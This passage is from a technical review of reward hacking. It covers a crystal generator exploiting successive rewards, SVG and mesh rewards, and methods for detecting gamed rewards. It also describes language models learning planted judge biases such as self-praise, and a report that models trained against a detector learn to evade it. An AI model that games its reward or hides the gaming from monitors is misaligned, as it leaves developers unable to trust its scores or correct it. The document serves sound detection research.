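| Both edge terms and length | 4.75 | 10.80 | 88.30 | 96.00 |
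| All terms | 4.55 | 10.75 | 88.45 | 96.00 |

The first pixel error may be a misprint, because the paper's main results give 9.48 for a model whose other three scores are the same. Either way, every reward greatly improved the drawings, and the choice of terms made little difference to the best scores. Pixel match alone achieved 98% of the full reward's improvement in LPIPS, and DreamSim alone achieved 92%. The paper reports that combining terms made training faster. Choosing each run's best checkpoint on the test pictures makes the small differences in best scores harder to trust.

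The ablation doesn't test the length term, which caused the collapse. No two rows differ only in that term, and the table doesn't include code length.

There is even less direct evidence for the repairs. The paper does not report how often each exploit occurred or give scores with and without each repair. The evidence is that the final models draw well. On the difficult pictures, the smaller model's pixel error fell from 9.48 to 4.79 and its LPIPS from 17.4 to 11.0. Measures outside the reward were less consistent on unfamiliar kinds of drawings. On emoji, pixel error and LPIPS improved, but SSIM fell from 81.4 to 72.2, which contradicts the paper's claim that every measure improved on this set. On icons, both SSIM and pixel error got worse, perhaps because a small shift in a thin line changes many pixels.

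In the text task, training on everyday photo captions raised the average accuracy rating from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5. A larger model from the same family as the training judge gave these ratings, so the two may miss the same errors. CLIP scores rose only from 22.5 to 24.4 on those captions and from 30.1 to 30.2 on icon prompts. A model that still wrote its prompts into the pictures would probably have raised its CLIP scores more, unless the evaluation also deleted the text. Counting text elements in the finished files would show whether the model had stopped doing this.

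## Crystal structures: five rewards and five exploits

Rodriguez and colleagues described how their SVG models gamed the reward, but they didn't report how often it happened. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*. They trained a crystal generator on a series of rewards, and it exploited five of them in turn. For the last two, they also reported results with and without the change that stopped the exploit.

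A crystal repeats a small block of atoms, the unit cell, in every direction. The generator, OMatG, generates the shape of the cell and the position and element of each atom. It samples each element in a single random draw with a known probability, so group-relative training can directly make an element more or less likely at a given position. Most earlier work on similar generators kept the elements fixed during reward training or changed them only indirectly. The main training runs lasted 750 rounds, each with four groups of 16 structures.

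### Measuring stability against known materials

A crystal's formation energy is its energy minus that of the pure elements it contains, usually in electronvolts per atom (eV/atom). A negative value means that making the crystal from its elements releases energy. The crystal is still unstable if its atoms would release even more energy by forming other substances. Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025), in *LeMat-GenBench*, give the example of Na₂Cl, which is unstable because ordinary salt plus leftover sodium has a lower energy.

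The energy above the hull takes these alternatives into account by comparing a crystal with the lowest-energy combination of known materials, or phases, that has the same overall composition. Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)* explains that the hull is the line connecting the stable phases on a graph of energy against composition. Unstable phases lie above this line. Materials Project's *Glossary of Terms* describes a distance of more than 0.2 eV/atom as very large.

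Suppose that elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −1 eV/atom. A new crystal, A₃B, has a formation energy of −0.4 eV/atom. The same atoms could instead form AB and leftover A, with an average of −0.5, so the new crystal lies 0.1 above the hull. If AB were missing from the database, the only competitors would be the pure elements at 0, and the same crystal would appear to lie 0.4 below the hull. A hull with few reference phases can therefore make an unstable crystal appear stable, because the phases it would decompose into may be missing.

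Chemists calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), a slow quantum-mechanical method. Prakash and colleagues' reward uses UMA, a neural network that predicts the energies much faster.

Their main measure of success is mSUN, the share of outputs that are metastable, unique and novel. In the benchmark LeMat-GenBench, an output is metastable if its energy is at most 0.1 eV/atom above the hull, unique if no other output in the set has the same structure, and novel if it matches none of about 5 million known structures. The best of the 12 generators that Betala and colleagues tested reached 15.8%.

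### The first four rewards

The earliest reward measured how little a structure changed during relaxation, a calculation that moves the atoms to lower their energy until the forces on them nearly vanish. A stable crystal should barely move, but atoms can also rest in a high-energy arrangement, like a ball in a hollow near the top of a mountain. When the calculation stopped at a loose force limit, the model produced structures that hardly moved but had implausible energies. With a strict limit, movement varied by only 0.045 ångström within a group, a tiny fraction of an atom's width. Prakash and colleagues call this variation noise, and learning stopped. They then switched to rewards based on energy.

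The next reward favoured low formation energy. Over 350 rounds, the share of outputs containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, and the share containing the metal ytterbium rose from 1% to 73%. Fluorine bonds strongly with metals, so many fluorides have very negative formation energies, but the same atoms can often be arranged in ways that have even lower energy. The median formation energy fell to −2.31 eV/atom, while the median distance above the hull was 1.08, the worst of the runs compared. Betala and colleagues had warned that formation energy favours such strongly bonded compositions. In their benchmark, the generator with the lowest average formation energy, Crystal-GFN, also had the highest average distance above the hull and produced no metastable structures.

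Prakash and colleagues then rewarded low energy relative to the hull, with no limit on how far below the hull a structure could score. The model moved to a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions that UMA places far below its own hull. The database has few competing phases there, and the paper attributes the apparent stability to this gap and to errors in UMA. Like a shape term of $1/d$, the reward grew without limit, so the largest errors earned the most. The repair was to clip the term:

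$$r_{stab} = -\text{clip}(E_{hull},\ 0,\ 1)$$

Here $E_{hull}$ is the energy above the hull. Every structure on or below the hull now scores 0, the maximum, so an erroneous prediction that a structure lies far below the hull adds no reward. A real material that is more stable than all known competing phases gets no extra reward either.

Clipping the term removed the incentive to seek ever-lower values, but the model could still score well easily where hulls were lenient. In a run that combined the clipped term with a geometry term, the model drifted towards two-element compounds that contained oxygen or fluorine and had few known competitors. The share of outputs containing fluorine rose from 11% to 59%. Two of these outputs, F₁₁O₃ and F₁₇O₃, each had six reference phases.

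A KL penalty of strength 0.005 on the choice of elements did not stop the drift. In test samples, the fluorine share still rose from 12% to 60%. The final setup combines a penalty ten times stronger with several guards, so the effect of the stronger penalty alone is unclear.

Requiring a minimum number of reference phases did work. The scoring code gives a structure credit only if at least 12 known phases made from the same elements lie within 0.001 eV/atom of the hull. With this rule, the fluorine share in test samples fell from 12% to 7%. The median output had about 32 reference phases, compared with 3 without the rule.

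### How abstention led to repacked metals

For structures on these sparse hulls, Prakash and colleagues used abstention, which sets the structure's advantage to zero and leaves it out of the group's mean and standard deviation. They chose this over a penalty because a stability claim based on so few references is unreliable but not necessarily wrong. Abstention avoids penalising a real discovery in a little-studied part of chemistry or reinforcing a false one.

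Suppose a group contains three well-referenced structures with rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and one structure on a sparse hull. With abstention, the first three have advantages of −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and the sparse one has 0. Training makes the worst of the well-referenced structures less likely and leaves the sparse one alone. If the sparse structure received a reward of −1 instead, its advantage would be −1.6, and the others would have 0, 0.5 and 1.1. Abstention therefore favors a structure on a sparse hull over a below-average structure on a well-referenced one.

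This guard created the fifth exploit. In a run with the final reward minus one guard, the share of outputs on sparse hulls rose from 19% to 58%. Nearly all the increase came from structures made of a single element, such as magnesium atoms packed in a cubic pattern.

These structures pass every test in mSUN. A new packing of a common metal such as magnesium has nearly the same energy as the metal's normal form, so it counts as metastable. If no known structure has exactly that packing, it also counts as novel, even though it is still the same metal and not a new compound.

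There are few references here because the structures contain only one element. The composition can't vary, so the hull is just the energy of the element's most stable form, and few other forms are close enough to count as references. The low count therefore doesn't make the stability claim doubtful, and DFT agreed with UMA on six of the seven single-element packings in the published checks. The more basic problem is that the novelty test counts a new arrangement of a known element as a new material.

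Abstention explains why training didn't remove these structures, but an advantage of zero doesn't directly make an output more likely. One possible source of the drift is the reward for compounds made mostly of one element. A published list of structures from an earlier version of the unguarded run includes AgLi₉, AgMg₉ and AgZn₁₉, all well-referenced and within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull. A model rewarded for choosing lithium for nine atoms out of ten may sometimes choose it for all ten, and nothing then discourages the result. Prakash and colleagues don't test this explanation.

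The results show that reward training caused the exploit. A second model, pre-trained on about 20 times as much data, had no single-element structures among its mSUN outputs before reward training and 104 per 1,000 outputs afterwards. With the smaller pre-training set and an earlier version of the reward, there were 253 single-element structures per 1,000 with groups of 16 and 307 with groups of 32, for the same total number of training samples. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives a related effect for language models that may decline to answer, where group size rather than the penalty for errors determines how often they abstain on some questions.

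The fix was to penalise single-element structures instead of exempting them. This reduced their number among the mSUN outputs from 242 to 2 per 1,000. In an earlier version of the reward, the same penalty left between 2 and 15 per 1,000 across three training runs with different random seeds.

### The final reward

The complete formula is

$$r = r_{pen} + c_{occ}\,(r_{stab} + r_{creat} - r_{pen}) + 0.4\,r_{mmd}, \qquad r_{pen} = -1$$

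The stability term $r_{stab}$ is the clipped energy above the hull, with three guards:

- A structure on a hull with fewer than 12 references abstains.
- A single-element structure gets a stability score of −1. This rule overrides abstention, which would otherwise protect every such structure.
- A structure more than 0.1 eV/atom below the hull also gets −1, because a value that low probably means that UMA has failed.

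The creativity term $r_{creat}$ is 1 for a structure that is both novel and unique and 0 for one that is neither. A structure that is only novel or only unique gets partial credit, based on its distance from the structures it matches. Prakash and colleagues adapted this term from Chemeleon2, another crystal generator, which Park and Walsh (2025) describe in *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*.

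The factor $c_{occ}$ discourages repeated compositions within a group of 16. It is 1 for up to three copies, then falls in equal steps to 0 at six. Without the final bonus, a novel, unique structure 0.05 eV/atom above the hull earns 0.95, but it earns −0.35 if five structures in the group share its composition.

The last term, $r_{mmd}$, ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for compositions that bring the overall mix of elements in a round of 64 structures closer to that of the training data. When the researchers removed it, the model settled on a narrow range of elements, which they describe as collapse rather than gaming. Park and Walsh observed a more extreme case when they removed the diversity terms from Chemeleon2's reward. The model repeated almost the same composition with slightly different atomic positions, and each version counted as unique and novel.

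The single-element guard is milder than a gate that removes the whole reward. A new packing of magnesium can still earn 1 for creativity, which brings its total to 0 before the bonus. A novel compound 1 eV/atom above the hull gets the same total, and a known compound gets about the same. The penalty was enough in practice. Single-element structures averaged 0.8% of outputs during guarded training, and one spike to 27% subsided without intervention.

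The scoring code relaxes each structure before computing any term. Without relaxation, the stability term would mostly measure how far the atoms were from their resting positions. Almost every structure would also count as novel, since at most 0.2% of raw outputs match a known structure, compared with 4% to 13% after relaxation. A creativity term that gave nearly every structure the maximum score would have no effect in group-relative training.

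### Guarding against single elements or penalising every sparse hull

The table compares four models on the benchmark, each with 2,500 outputs. The last column gives the approximate number of mSUN compounds on hulls with at least 12 references, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | mSUN | Single-element structures | Compounds | Well-referenced compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 13.4% | 7 | 329 | 263 |
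| Without the single-element guard | 37.6% | 502 | 437 | 344 |
| Penalty for every sparse hull | 33.6% | 1 | 840 | 811 |
| Final reward | 45.5% | 4 | 1,134 | 871 |

Without the guard, mSUN nearly tripled, but the number of compounds rose by only a third, because 53.5% of the mSUN outputs were single elements. With the guard, the model produced 2.6 times as many compounds.

Penalising every structure on a sparse hull also removed the exploit, but mSUN was about 12 percentage points lower than with the final reward. Most of that difference comes from compounds on sparse hulls, whose stability is uncertain. Among well-referenced compounds, the final reward produced only about 60 more, or 7%, and the table has one training run per setting, so another run could reverse that advantage. The final reward's abstention is clearly better only for a researcher who values the uncertain candidates. Prakash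 and colleagues regard them as leads whose stability could be settled by further DFT calculations on the missing phases.

The final model did no better on the stricter test of how many structures were unique, novel and on or below the hull, with 8 before reward training and 7 afterwards. The clipped term may be part of the reason, since moving a structure from 0.08 above the hull to the hull adds only 0.08 to its reward. The share of outputs that passed the benchmark's basic validity checks also fell, from 94.1% to 69.8%. The mSUN figures already account for this drop, but the reward evidently did not enforce some requirement for a valid crystal.

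### Selection and frozen elements

The improvement might have come simply from generating many structures and keeping the good ones. To test this, the researchers drew 47,795 structures from the original model, about as many as the 48,000 generated during training, ranked them by the stability term, and submitted the best 2,500. Only 7.7% qualified as mSUN, because most were known materials (the novelty rate was 11.5%).

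This result shows that selecting for stability alone favours rediscovery, but it is a weak test of selection in general. If 13.4% of the larger pool also met the mSUN criteria, the pool contained about 6,400 suitable structures, more than enough to fill all 2,500 places. A pool that large would contain some duplicates, but a ranking that also considered novelty could have done much better. The stability ranking did find 72 structures that passed the stricter test, about ten times as many as the final model produced.

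A second control froze the choice of elements and trained only the atoms' positions and the shape of the cell. Its mSUN was 9.8%, lower than before training. Prakash and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from training the choice of elements. But the control also dropped the creativity and diversity terms, which make little sense when all 16 members of a group have the same composition, so the two runs differ in more than the frozen elements.

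Letting the model choose the elements also made most of the exploits possible. A model can't drift towards fluorides or pure magnesium if someone else chooses the composition. *CrystalReasoner* (Wu, Falletta and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on requests that always include a chemical formula, and its reward counts stability only for structures that pass basic validity checks. This should leave the model much less room to choose compositions with lenient hulls, but it also means the model can't discover a promising formula by itself.

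### Swapping rewards with Chemeleon2

Prakash and colleagues also trained each generator with the other's reward. Chemeleon2 generates a compressed code from which a frozen decoder determines the atoms, so reward training affects the elements only indirectly. The table gives mSUN, with the approximate number of well-referenced compounds in brackets.

| Reward | OMatG | Chemeleon2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues' final reward | 45.5% (871) | 43.7% (1,070) |
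| Chemeleon2's own reward | 18.6% (362) | 36.6% (843) |

The final reward gave a higher mSUN in both generators. But if only well-referenced compounds count, the best result came from Chemeleon2, where 2.1% of the mSUN outputs were on sparse hulls. The two generators trained on their own rewards are also much closer by this count, at 871 and 843.

The result for Chemeleon2 depends heavily on whether structures are relaxed before scoring. Its training normally scores them unrelaxed, as did the run that reached 43.7%. When the researchers relaxed the structures first, as they do for OMatG, the same reward reached only 23.5%, well below Chemeleon2's own reward. They ran each setting only once, and the reason for the gap is unclear.

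Chemeleon2's reward may have done poorly in OMatG because of how it scales its terms. It rescales each term to run from 0 to 1 in every batch, although the original energy scores vary about 60 times as much as the composition diversity scores. This weakened the energy term, on which metastability depends. In a diagnostic, only about 30% of the useful differences within a group came from energy. During training, the average composition diversity score rose from 0.47 to 0.65, while the energy score rose only from 0.04 to 0.13.

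The swap also exposed an omission in that reward. Single-element structures made up 4.1% of OMatG's mSUN outputs, or 7.5% without relaxation. The share is only 1.0% for Chemeleon2's released model, because its decoder rarely produces such structures. A reward that works safely with one generator can therefore leave a gap when used with another that has more freedom.

### What DFT could confirm

The reward and the benchmark both estimate energy with neural networks, so the model could have learned to exploit errors the networks share. Prakash and colleagues therefore checked some structures with DFT, which no reward used. On well-referenced hulls, DFT and UMA agreed in 63 of 67 cases on whether a structure was metastable. Their energies differed by 0.016 eV/atom on average.

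These checks cover several stages of the project, and only 22 of the 67 structures came from the final model. DFT agreed with UMA on 20 of those, including Co₁₀Ho, which UMA put at 0.101 eV/atom above the hull and DFT at 0.283. That is the largest error in the set, but it counts as agreement because both values are above the limit. The average error was larger for the final model's structures than for those from the earlier unguarded run (0.026 against 0.009 eV/atom). This could mean that training led the model to compositions where UMA is less accurate, but the samples are small and include compositions that the researchers deliberately chose to probe.

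DFT can't settle stability claims on sparse hulls, because it can correct the new structure's energy but can't supply the missing competitors. DFT agreed with UMA on 19 of 21 such structures, including both oxygen–fluorine compounds from the fourth exploit. An independent energy calculation therefore seemed to confirm outputs that the researchers considered an exploit.

### When the benchmark accepts the exploit

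The reward shares several components with the benchmark, so some improvement on the benchmark is almost automatic. Both measure novelty and uniqueness, and both use hulls from the same data. UMA, which the reward uses, is also one of the benchmark's three energy models, at least two of which must agree. The benchmark's novelty test is harder, because the reward compared outputs only with the training set.

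To measure part of this overlap, the researchers removed the creativity term. The model still reached 39.3%, so they attribute about 80% of the gain over the original model to a reward that optimises neither novelty nor uniqueness. That description is slightly generous, since the reward still had two diversity terms that discourage repetition. The published percentages also show that the creativity term added 156 mSUN structures, about 130 of them on sparse hulls.

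More overlap would not have revealed the single-element exploit, because neither the benchmark nor the unguarded reward detects it. Other evaluations also miss it. When the researchers ran 20 of the repacked elements through the evaluation code of MatterGen, another generator, it classed 16 as stable, unique and novel. The repacked elements also meet Chemeleon2's definition of mSUN.

A larger database generally helps with sparse hulls. Betala and colleagues found that replacing a small reference set with about 5 million structures cut the share of stable structures from one generator, PLaID++, from 27.2% to 6.4%. But the unguarded run's single-element structures passed even with the larger set. Prakash and colleagues recommend reporting the number of reference phases behind every benchmark result, as they do for their own.

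Even that count would miss structures that are almost pure elements. The final model's DFT sample includes HgK₁₉, which passes the single-element guard and has 14 references in its hull. In 7 of the 22 well-referenced structures in that sample, one element makes up at least 80% of the atoms. Energy above the hull is averaged over all atoms, so a foreign atom that raises the total energy by 1 eV adds only 0.05 eV/atom in a cell of 20, half the limit for metastability. Some of these structures may be real alloys, and the paper doesn't classify them as an exploit. Still, the averaging makes it easy for them to score well, and no term in the reward discourages them.

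## How to detect that a composite reward is being gamed

Repacked magnesium passed every test in the crystal benchmark, but it can be detected by counting the elements in each structure. Many useful checks take about as little effort, and a developer can run several before training starts.

### Scoring deliberately bad outputs

The developer takes a few dozen inputs that each have a good output, such as an artist's mesh, and makes several bad outputs for each input. The full reward code, including the gates, then scores all the outputs. If a bad output scores higher than the good output for the same input, the reward has a weakness that training could exploit.

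| Bad output | How to make it | What it can still score well on | What should reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty mesh | Delete every face | Terms that count defects | A check that a surface exists |
| Cube | Use the same cube for every input | Quads, closed surface | Shape match |
| Bounding box | Fit a box around the reference | Quads, closed surface, part of the silhouette score | A stricter standard for shape |
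| Duplicated faces | Add a second copy of every face in the same place | Shape match, and sometimes the absence of holes | A count of non-manifold edges |
| Shredded surface | Pull every triangle slightly away from its neighbours | Shape match | Counts of components and boundary edges |

An empty mesh has no thin triangles or loose fragments, so PostMesh's four defect terms could give it 0.30 if the code treats zero faults in zero faces as a perfect score. The decoding gate may reject it first, however. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which builds training tasks for computer-using agents, describes a scoring script with a similar fault. The script gave 0.3 points if a spreadsheet existed at the right location, so an empty file would have earned them.

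Duplicating every face in a mesh can hide a hole. Each edge on the hole's rim then belongs to two faces instead of one, so the boundary edge ratio drops to zero unless the code removes duplicates first. The other edges belong to four faces instead of two, so counting non-manifold edges reveals the duplication.

The gap in the shredded surface matters because scoring code often merges corners that lie at the same point. Kwon's code does this before it counts components, so triangles separated without a gap would rejoin.

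When a gate's result depends on the other outputs in the group, as with PostMesh's distance gate, the developer should score each bad output twice, once among good outputs and once among only bad ones.

An evaluator stress test changes one property of an output and checks whether the reward responds as it should. Removing a chair leg should lower the reward, while splitting every quad into four should not raise it much. The topology formula printed in the Mesh-Pro paper fails the second test, because splitting the quads of a square sheet quadruples its value. Testing a learned judge requires pairs of real examples, like the 202 pairs of sound and flawed images that Hong and colleagues collected. In one pair, which showed a bird above a pair of scissors, the human-preference judge HPS gave 0.280 to the sound image and 0.299 to the flawed one. The object detector gave both images the same score.

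All these tests depend on someone thinking of the failure. A developer who tries only cubes and boxes won't discover that a smoothed lump also scores well.

### Reading the highest-scoring samples from the untrained model

Sampling from the model before any reward training can reveal failures that the developer didn't think of. The developer draws many samples per input, ranks them by reward, and compares the top ones with some from the middle. Repeating this for each reward term shows what kind of output gets the maximum score on it.

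Inspecting samples finds only exploits that the model already produces. If one output in 1,000 is an exploit, 100 samples have about a 10% chance of including one, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. Training draws far more samples than anyone will inspect, so it can find exploits that inspection misses.

Checking what the highest-scoring samples have in common also helps. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in a reward and recorded when the model learned to exploit them. In their environment, CHERRL, an AI judge scores a language model's answers, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if an answer has a planted feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They define the onset of hacking as the training step at which the bonus has noticeably raised the average reward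 and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

Training found a weakness sooner if good answers already tended to have the planted feature. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in failed ones. The table shows the six runs in which hacking occurred.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset of hacking |
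|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Following instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |

Six runs of one small model are limited evidence, but the order is the same in both tasks. For a mesh generator, this suggests checking whether the highest-scoring samples share some irrelevant feature, such as a low face count. In two other runs, the model never exploited the planted weakness.

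### Watching each part of the reward during training

The total reward can rise while one of its terms collapses, as shape match did when the cube replaced the chair in the earlier example. Plotting each term separately makes this obvious. *RF-Agent* (2026), a system in which a language model writes and revises reward functions, tracks the maximum, mean and minimum of every component at regular intervals. The maximum and minimum are useful because an exploit may first appear as a few outputs with unusual scores.

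The developer should also plot each gate's pass rate separately. If the pass rate falls while the average reward rises, the outputs that pass are scoring high enough to offset the extra failures. This comparison doesn't work for gates whose limits are set relative to a group, because those limits move with the model. For those gates, the developer should plot the raw measurement and compare it with the original model's on the same inputs.

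A histogram can show outputs gathering just past a threshold. Suppose a gate requires 12 reference phases, as in the crystal reward. If 3% of the original model's structures have 12 to 14 references and 20% of the trained model's do, those structures are worth inspecting. They aren't necessarily exploits, since a reasonable compromise between two goals can also end up at a threshold.

Output size is easy to record and would have revealed several of the exploits described earlier. PostMesh's meshes lost faces when its reward lacked the face-count term, and the SVG model's code kept getting shorter. Diversity is harder to measure because each output may look fine even when the model has collapsed onto a few designs. The developer has to compare outputs across random seeds for the same input and across different inputs. For crystals, the share of structures that contain each element is a useful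 measure of both diversity and drift.

Some drift is hard to see without an earlier output for comparison. Ban and colleagues detect unrequested garbled text from a single picture, because such text is wrong in itself. But a photorealistic picture may suit its prompt, so to detect drift towards photorealism, they compare each picture with one that the frozen original model made from the same prompt. A mesh developer can do the same by keeping a fixed set of inputs and viewing the old and new outputs side by side.

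These plots cover only the properties that someone measures. If quads start to run the wrong way across a joint, every curve may still look normal, and only someone who inspects the meshes is likely to notice.

### Automated monitors and their false alarms

Looking at outputs takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In CHERRL, a language-model agent reads the prompts, outputs and total scores from a training log, without access to the planted bonus. It compares early outputs with late ones, guesses what the model being trained is exploiting, counts how often that feature occurs and narrows down when its frequency began to rise sharply.

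The best version found hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. One of them also raised an alarm 146 steps early in a run it did catch. Every run contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would flag a healthy run.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six statistical detectors for agents in games, robot simulations and similar environments. One detector raises an alarm when the correlation between the training reward and the true objective falls more than 0.5 below its expected value. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors found 81.7% of the hacking, and 21.6% of their alarms were false. Some of the detectors need a measured true objective, which is easier to obtain in a simulated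 environment than for an artist's mesh. For meshes, the closest substitute is a held-out measure. A developer could track its correlation with the reward across checkpoints.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested six general-purpose language models, without extra training, as detectors of reward hacking on 5,021 text transcripts. About half the transcripts were of coding or tool-use tasks in which hacking might occur. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest false-alarm rate, flagging 2.2% of clean responses, and was 93.4% accurate overall. GPT-5 Nano had the highest, flagging 35.3%. The four strongest detectors that covered all the data were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long tool-use tasks than on the rest.

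When hacking is rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are exploits, and a detector finds 90% of them while flagging 2.2% of the clean ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 218 false ones. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the 308 flagged outputs instead of all 10,000, but it would be a poor basis for automatically stopping a training run.

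Evaluators can also search the code of CAD programs and SVG files directly for signs of gaming. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studies programs written by language models and selected by a benchmark. A text search for branches that test the benchmark's settings found every winning program that used such an explicit condition to game the benchmark. Counting text commands in SVG files is just as easy, but both searches would miss less obvious versions of the same tricks, such as letters drawn as curves.

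### Comparing the reward with a trusted measure

After training, the main check is whether outputs improved on a measure other than the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* tests this on models that receive a picture with a question and should answer harmless requests but refuse risky ones. A large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judges each answer and compares it with the answer from before reinforcement learning.

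One reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusal. After training on it, the smallest model hacked the reward in 42.6% of answers, and average quality fell by 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding a keyword comparison with a reference answer reduced hacking to 25.5% and raised average quality by 0.21. But 40% of the answers were worse than before, which the average alone would not have shown.

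Part of that 40% could be noise, since a judge comparing two answers from an unchanged model would also call one of them worse some of the time. A developer can estimate that noise by having the judge compare answers that the original model generated with different random seeds.

The paper also reports the hacking rate among answers whose training reward had increased. If that rate is higher than the overall rate, the reward gains are concentrated in bad answers. The paper treats this as proof that training created new failures, but the formula doesn't account for whether the earlier answer to the same question was also bad. The measure is still useful for choosing what to inspect, because a mesh developer can start with the objects whose reward rose most.

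A comparison between training methods should also account for how far each one has raised the reward. Otherwise, a method that has barely changed the model may look safer than one that has improved it. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trains every image generator to an aesthetic score of about 6.0, compares the other measures, and repeats the comparison at several reward levels. Its own method performed well at scores below 7 but declined slightly above that, which a test at a single level could have missed.

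### PostMesh's unrewarded measures

Because the strip, topology and defect scores overlap with PostMesh's reward, Kwon measured three properties that no reward term calculates. The first is how well a mesh survives Loop subdivision, a standard smoothing method that splits every triangle into four and moves the corners. Kwon applied it twice and counted faces that flipped over, cut through other faces or met at an extreme crease. The second is the share of non-manifold edges. The third is how many flat pieces, called charts, UV unwrapping cuts the surface into for painting. Kwon unwrapped every mesh with the same software and compared the number of charts per 1,000 faces with that of the artist's version.

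| Measure on 300 test objects, lower is better | MeshFlow | PostMesh |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped faces after subdivision | 1.10% | 0.51% |
| Self-intersecting faces after subdivision | 3.43% | 1.50% |
| Faces at extreme creases after subdivision | 0.39% | 0.16% |
| Non-manifold edges | 11.04% | 4.78% |
| Difference from the artist in charts per 1,000 faces | 84.3 | 70.1 |

PostMesh's meshes have about 20% more faces than MeshFlow's, which can lower these percentages without any repair. If the number of defects had stayed the same, the share of self-intersecting faces would have fallen only to about 2.9%, and non-manifold edges only to about 9.2%. The actual improvements are much larger, so they can't come mainly from the extra faces.

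The UV result is weaker. If the number of charts stayed the same, 20% more faces would lower the number of charts per 1,000 faces by about 16%. The difference from the artist's mesh fell by 17%. If MeshFlow's outputs usually have more charts than the artist's, the increase in faces could explain the whole improvement.

The generator FastMesh is a more extreme example of this problem. Its meshes average 12,490 faces, and only 0.09% of those faces flip after subdivision, the best result of any method. But 79% of its edges are non-manifold, so many 3D tools would reject the meshes. One favourable measure is therefore not enough to show that a mesh is good, and percentages should be reported with raw counts.

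These measures are also related to the reward. PostMesh penalises thin triangles, which make subdivision unstable, and vertices with too many edges, which pinch the smoothed surface. Quad strips end at non-manifold edges, so removing those edges can also improve the strip score. The results are good evidence that the terms improved something useful beyond their own scores, but much weaker evidence about properties the reward does not cover, such as whether strips follow a character's joints.

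### A blind comparison by a vision-language model

Kwon also had Claude Opus 5.5 compare PostMesh with one other generator at a time on 60 objects outside the main test set. Claude received pictures of the input and two outputs labelled only A and B, each from four directions. The pictures showed every triangle edge, with the backs of faces tinted red. Claude had to choose one output, and it saw each pair in both orders. If it chose a different output when the order changed, each method got half a point.

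PostMesh won 80% of the comparisons with MeshFlow and 62.5% of those with Mesh Silksong, a much slower generator. If each object counts as one independent vote, the 95% ranges are about 70–90% and 50–75%, so the improvement over MeshFlow is clear but the advantage over Mesh Silksong is uncertain.

This test can catch some failures that the reward misses, because the judge sees the whole layout, not just a formula's summary of it. However, its instructions listed regular edges, thin triangles, loose fragments, holes, flipped faces and fidelity to the input as criteria, and most of these also appear in the reward or its gates. The judge's preference is therefore evidence that PostMesh meets those criteria better, but it doesn't show that they are the right criteria.

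The judge's pictures are also taken from above, at 25 degrees, so the crate without a bottom could score well with the judge as well as on the reward. The defect score would detect the missing bottom, since it counts faces next to a hole.

Still pictures also can't show whether a mesh is easier to edit. Kwon considered a study with professional artists too expensive, but timing even a few artists as they repaired, posed and painted meshes from both models would test ease of editing more directly.

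### What makes a check independent

The main objection to held-out measures is that they may correlate with the reward and share its weaknesses. Suppose a training run is equally likely to have produced a real improvement or an exploit, and a check passes 90% of real improvements. If it passes only 10% of exploits, a pass raises the probability of a real improvement from 50% to 90%. If it passes 80% of exploits, the probability rises only to 53%. A check can therefore be accurate on ordinary outputs and still provide almost no evidence about hacking.

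In CHERRL, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of whether answers follow exact instructions, while one trained without any bonus scored 33.3. But the self-praising model scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, at 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hacked style matched the preferences of the Arena-Hard judge. This didn't happen with the models trained on medical questions, where the self-praising model scored lower than its counterpart on Arena-Hard too.

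Two measures are therefore independent only to the extent that they make different errors, and measures with different formulas can still make the same ones. The judge in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* belongs to the same Qwen3-VL family as the models it evaluates. In that paper's chart task, it also supplied part of one training reward. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5% with that reward, but the same judge measured the drop. OuroReward's unseen judges are a better check because they took no part in training, though several AI judges may still penalize or miss the same things. Physical calculations can have this problem too. DFT, for example, confirmed doubtful crystals because it used the same incomplete list of competitors.

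A check also loses independence if it influences training. *hacktrace* (2026), which develops detectors for gamed code, warns that a model trained against a detector can learn to hide its gaming instead of stopping, and reports such evasion of a text-based detector. The influence can also be indirect. A developer who tries 20 sets of weights and keeps the one with the best held-out score has partly optimised that score, even though the model never trained on it. *Gaming Without an Attacker* found that 3 of 12 task descriptions disclosed the settings reserved for the final test. Removing the disclosure in a controlled experiment revealed that programs had failed to generalise. At least one measure should stay unused until the developer has finalised the reward, the checkpoint and the other settings.

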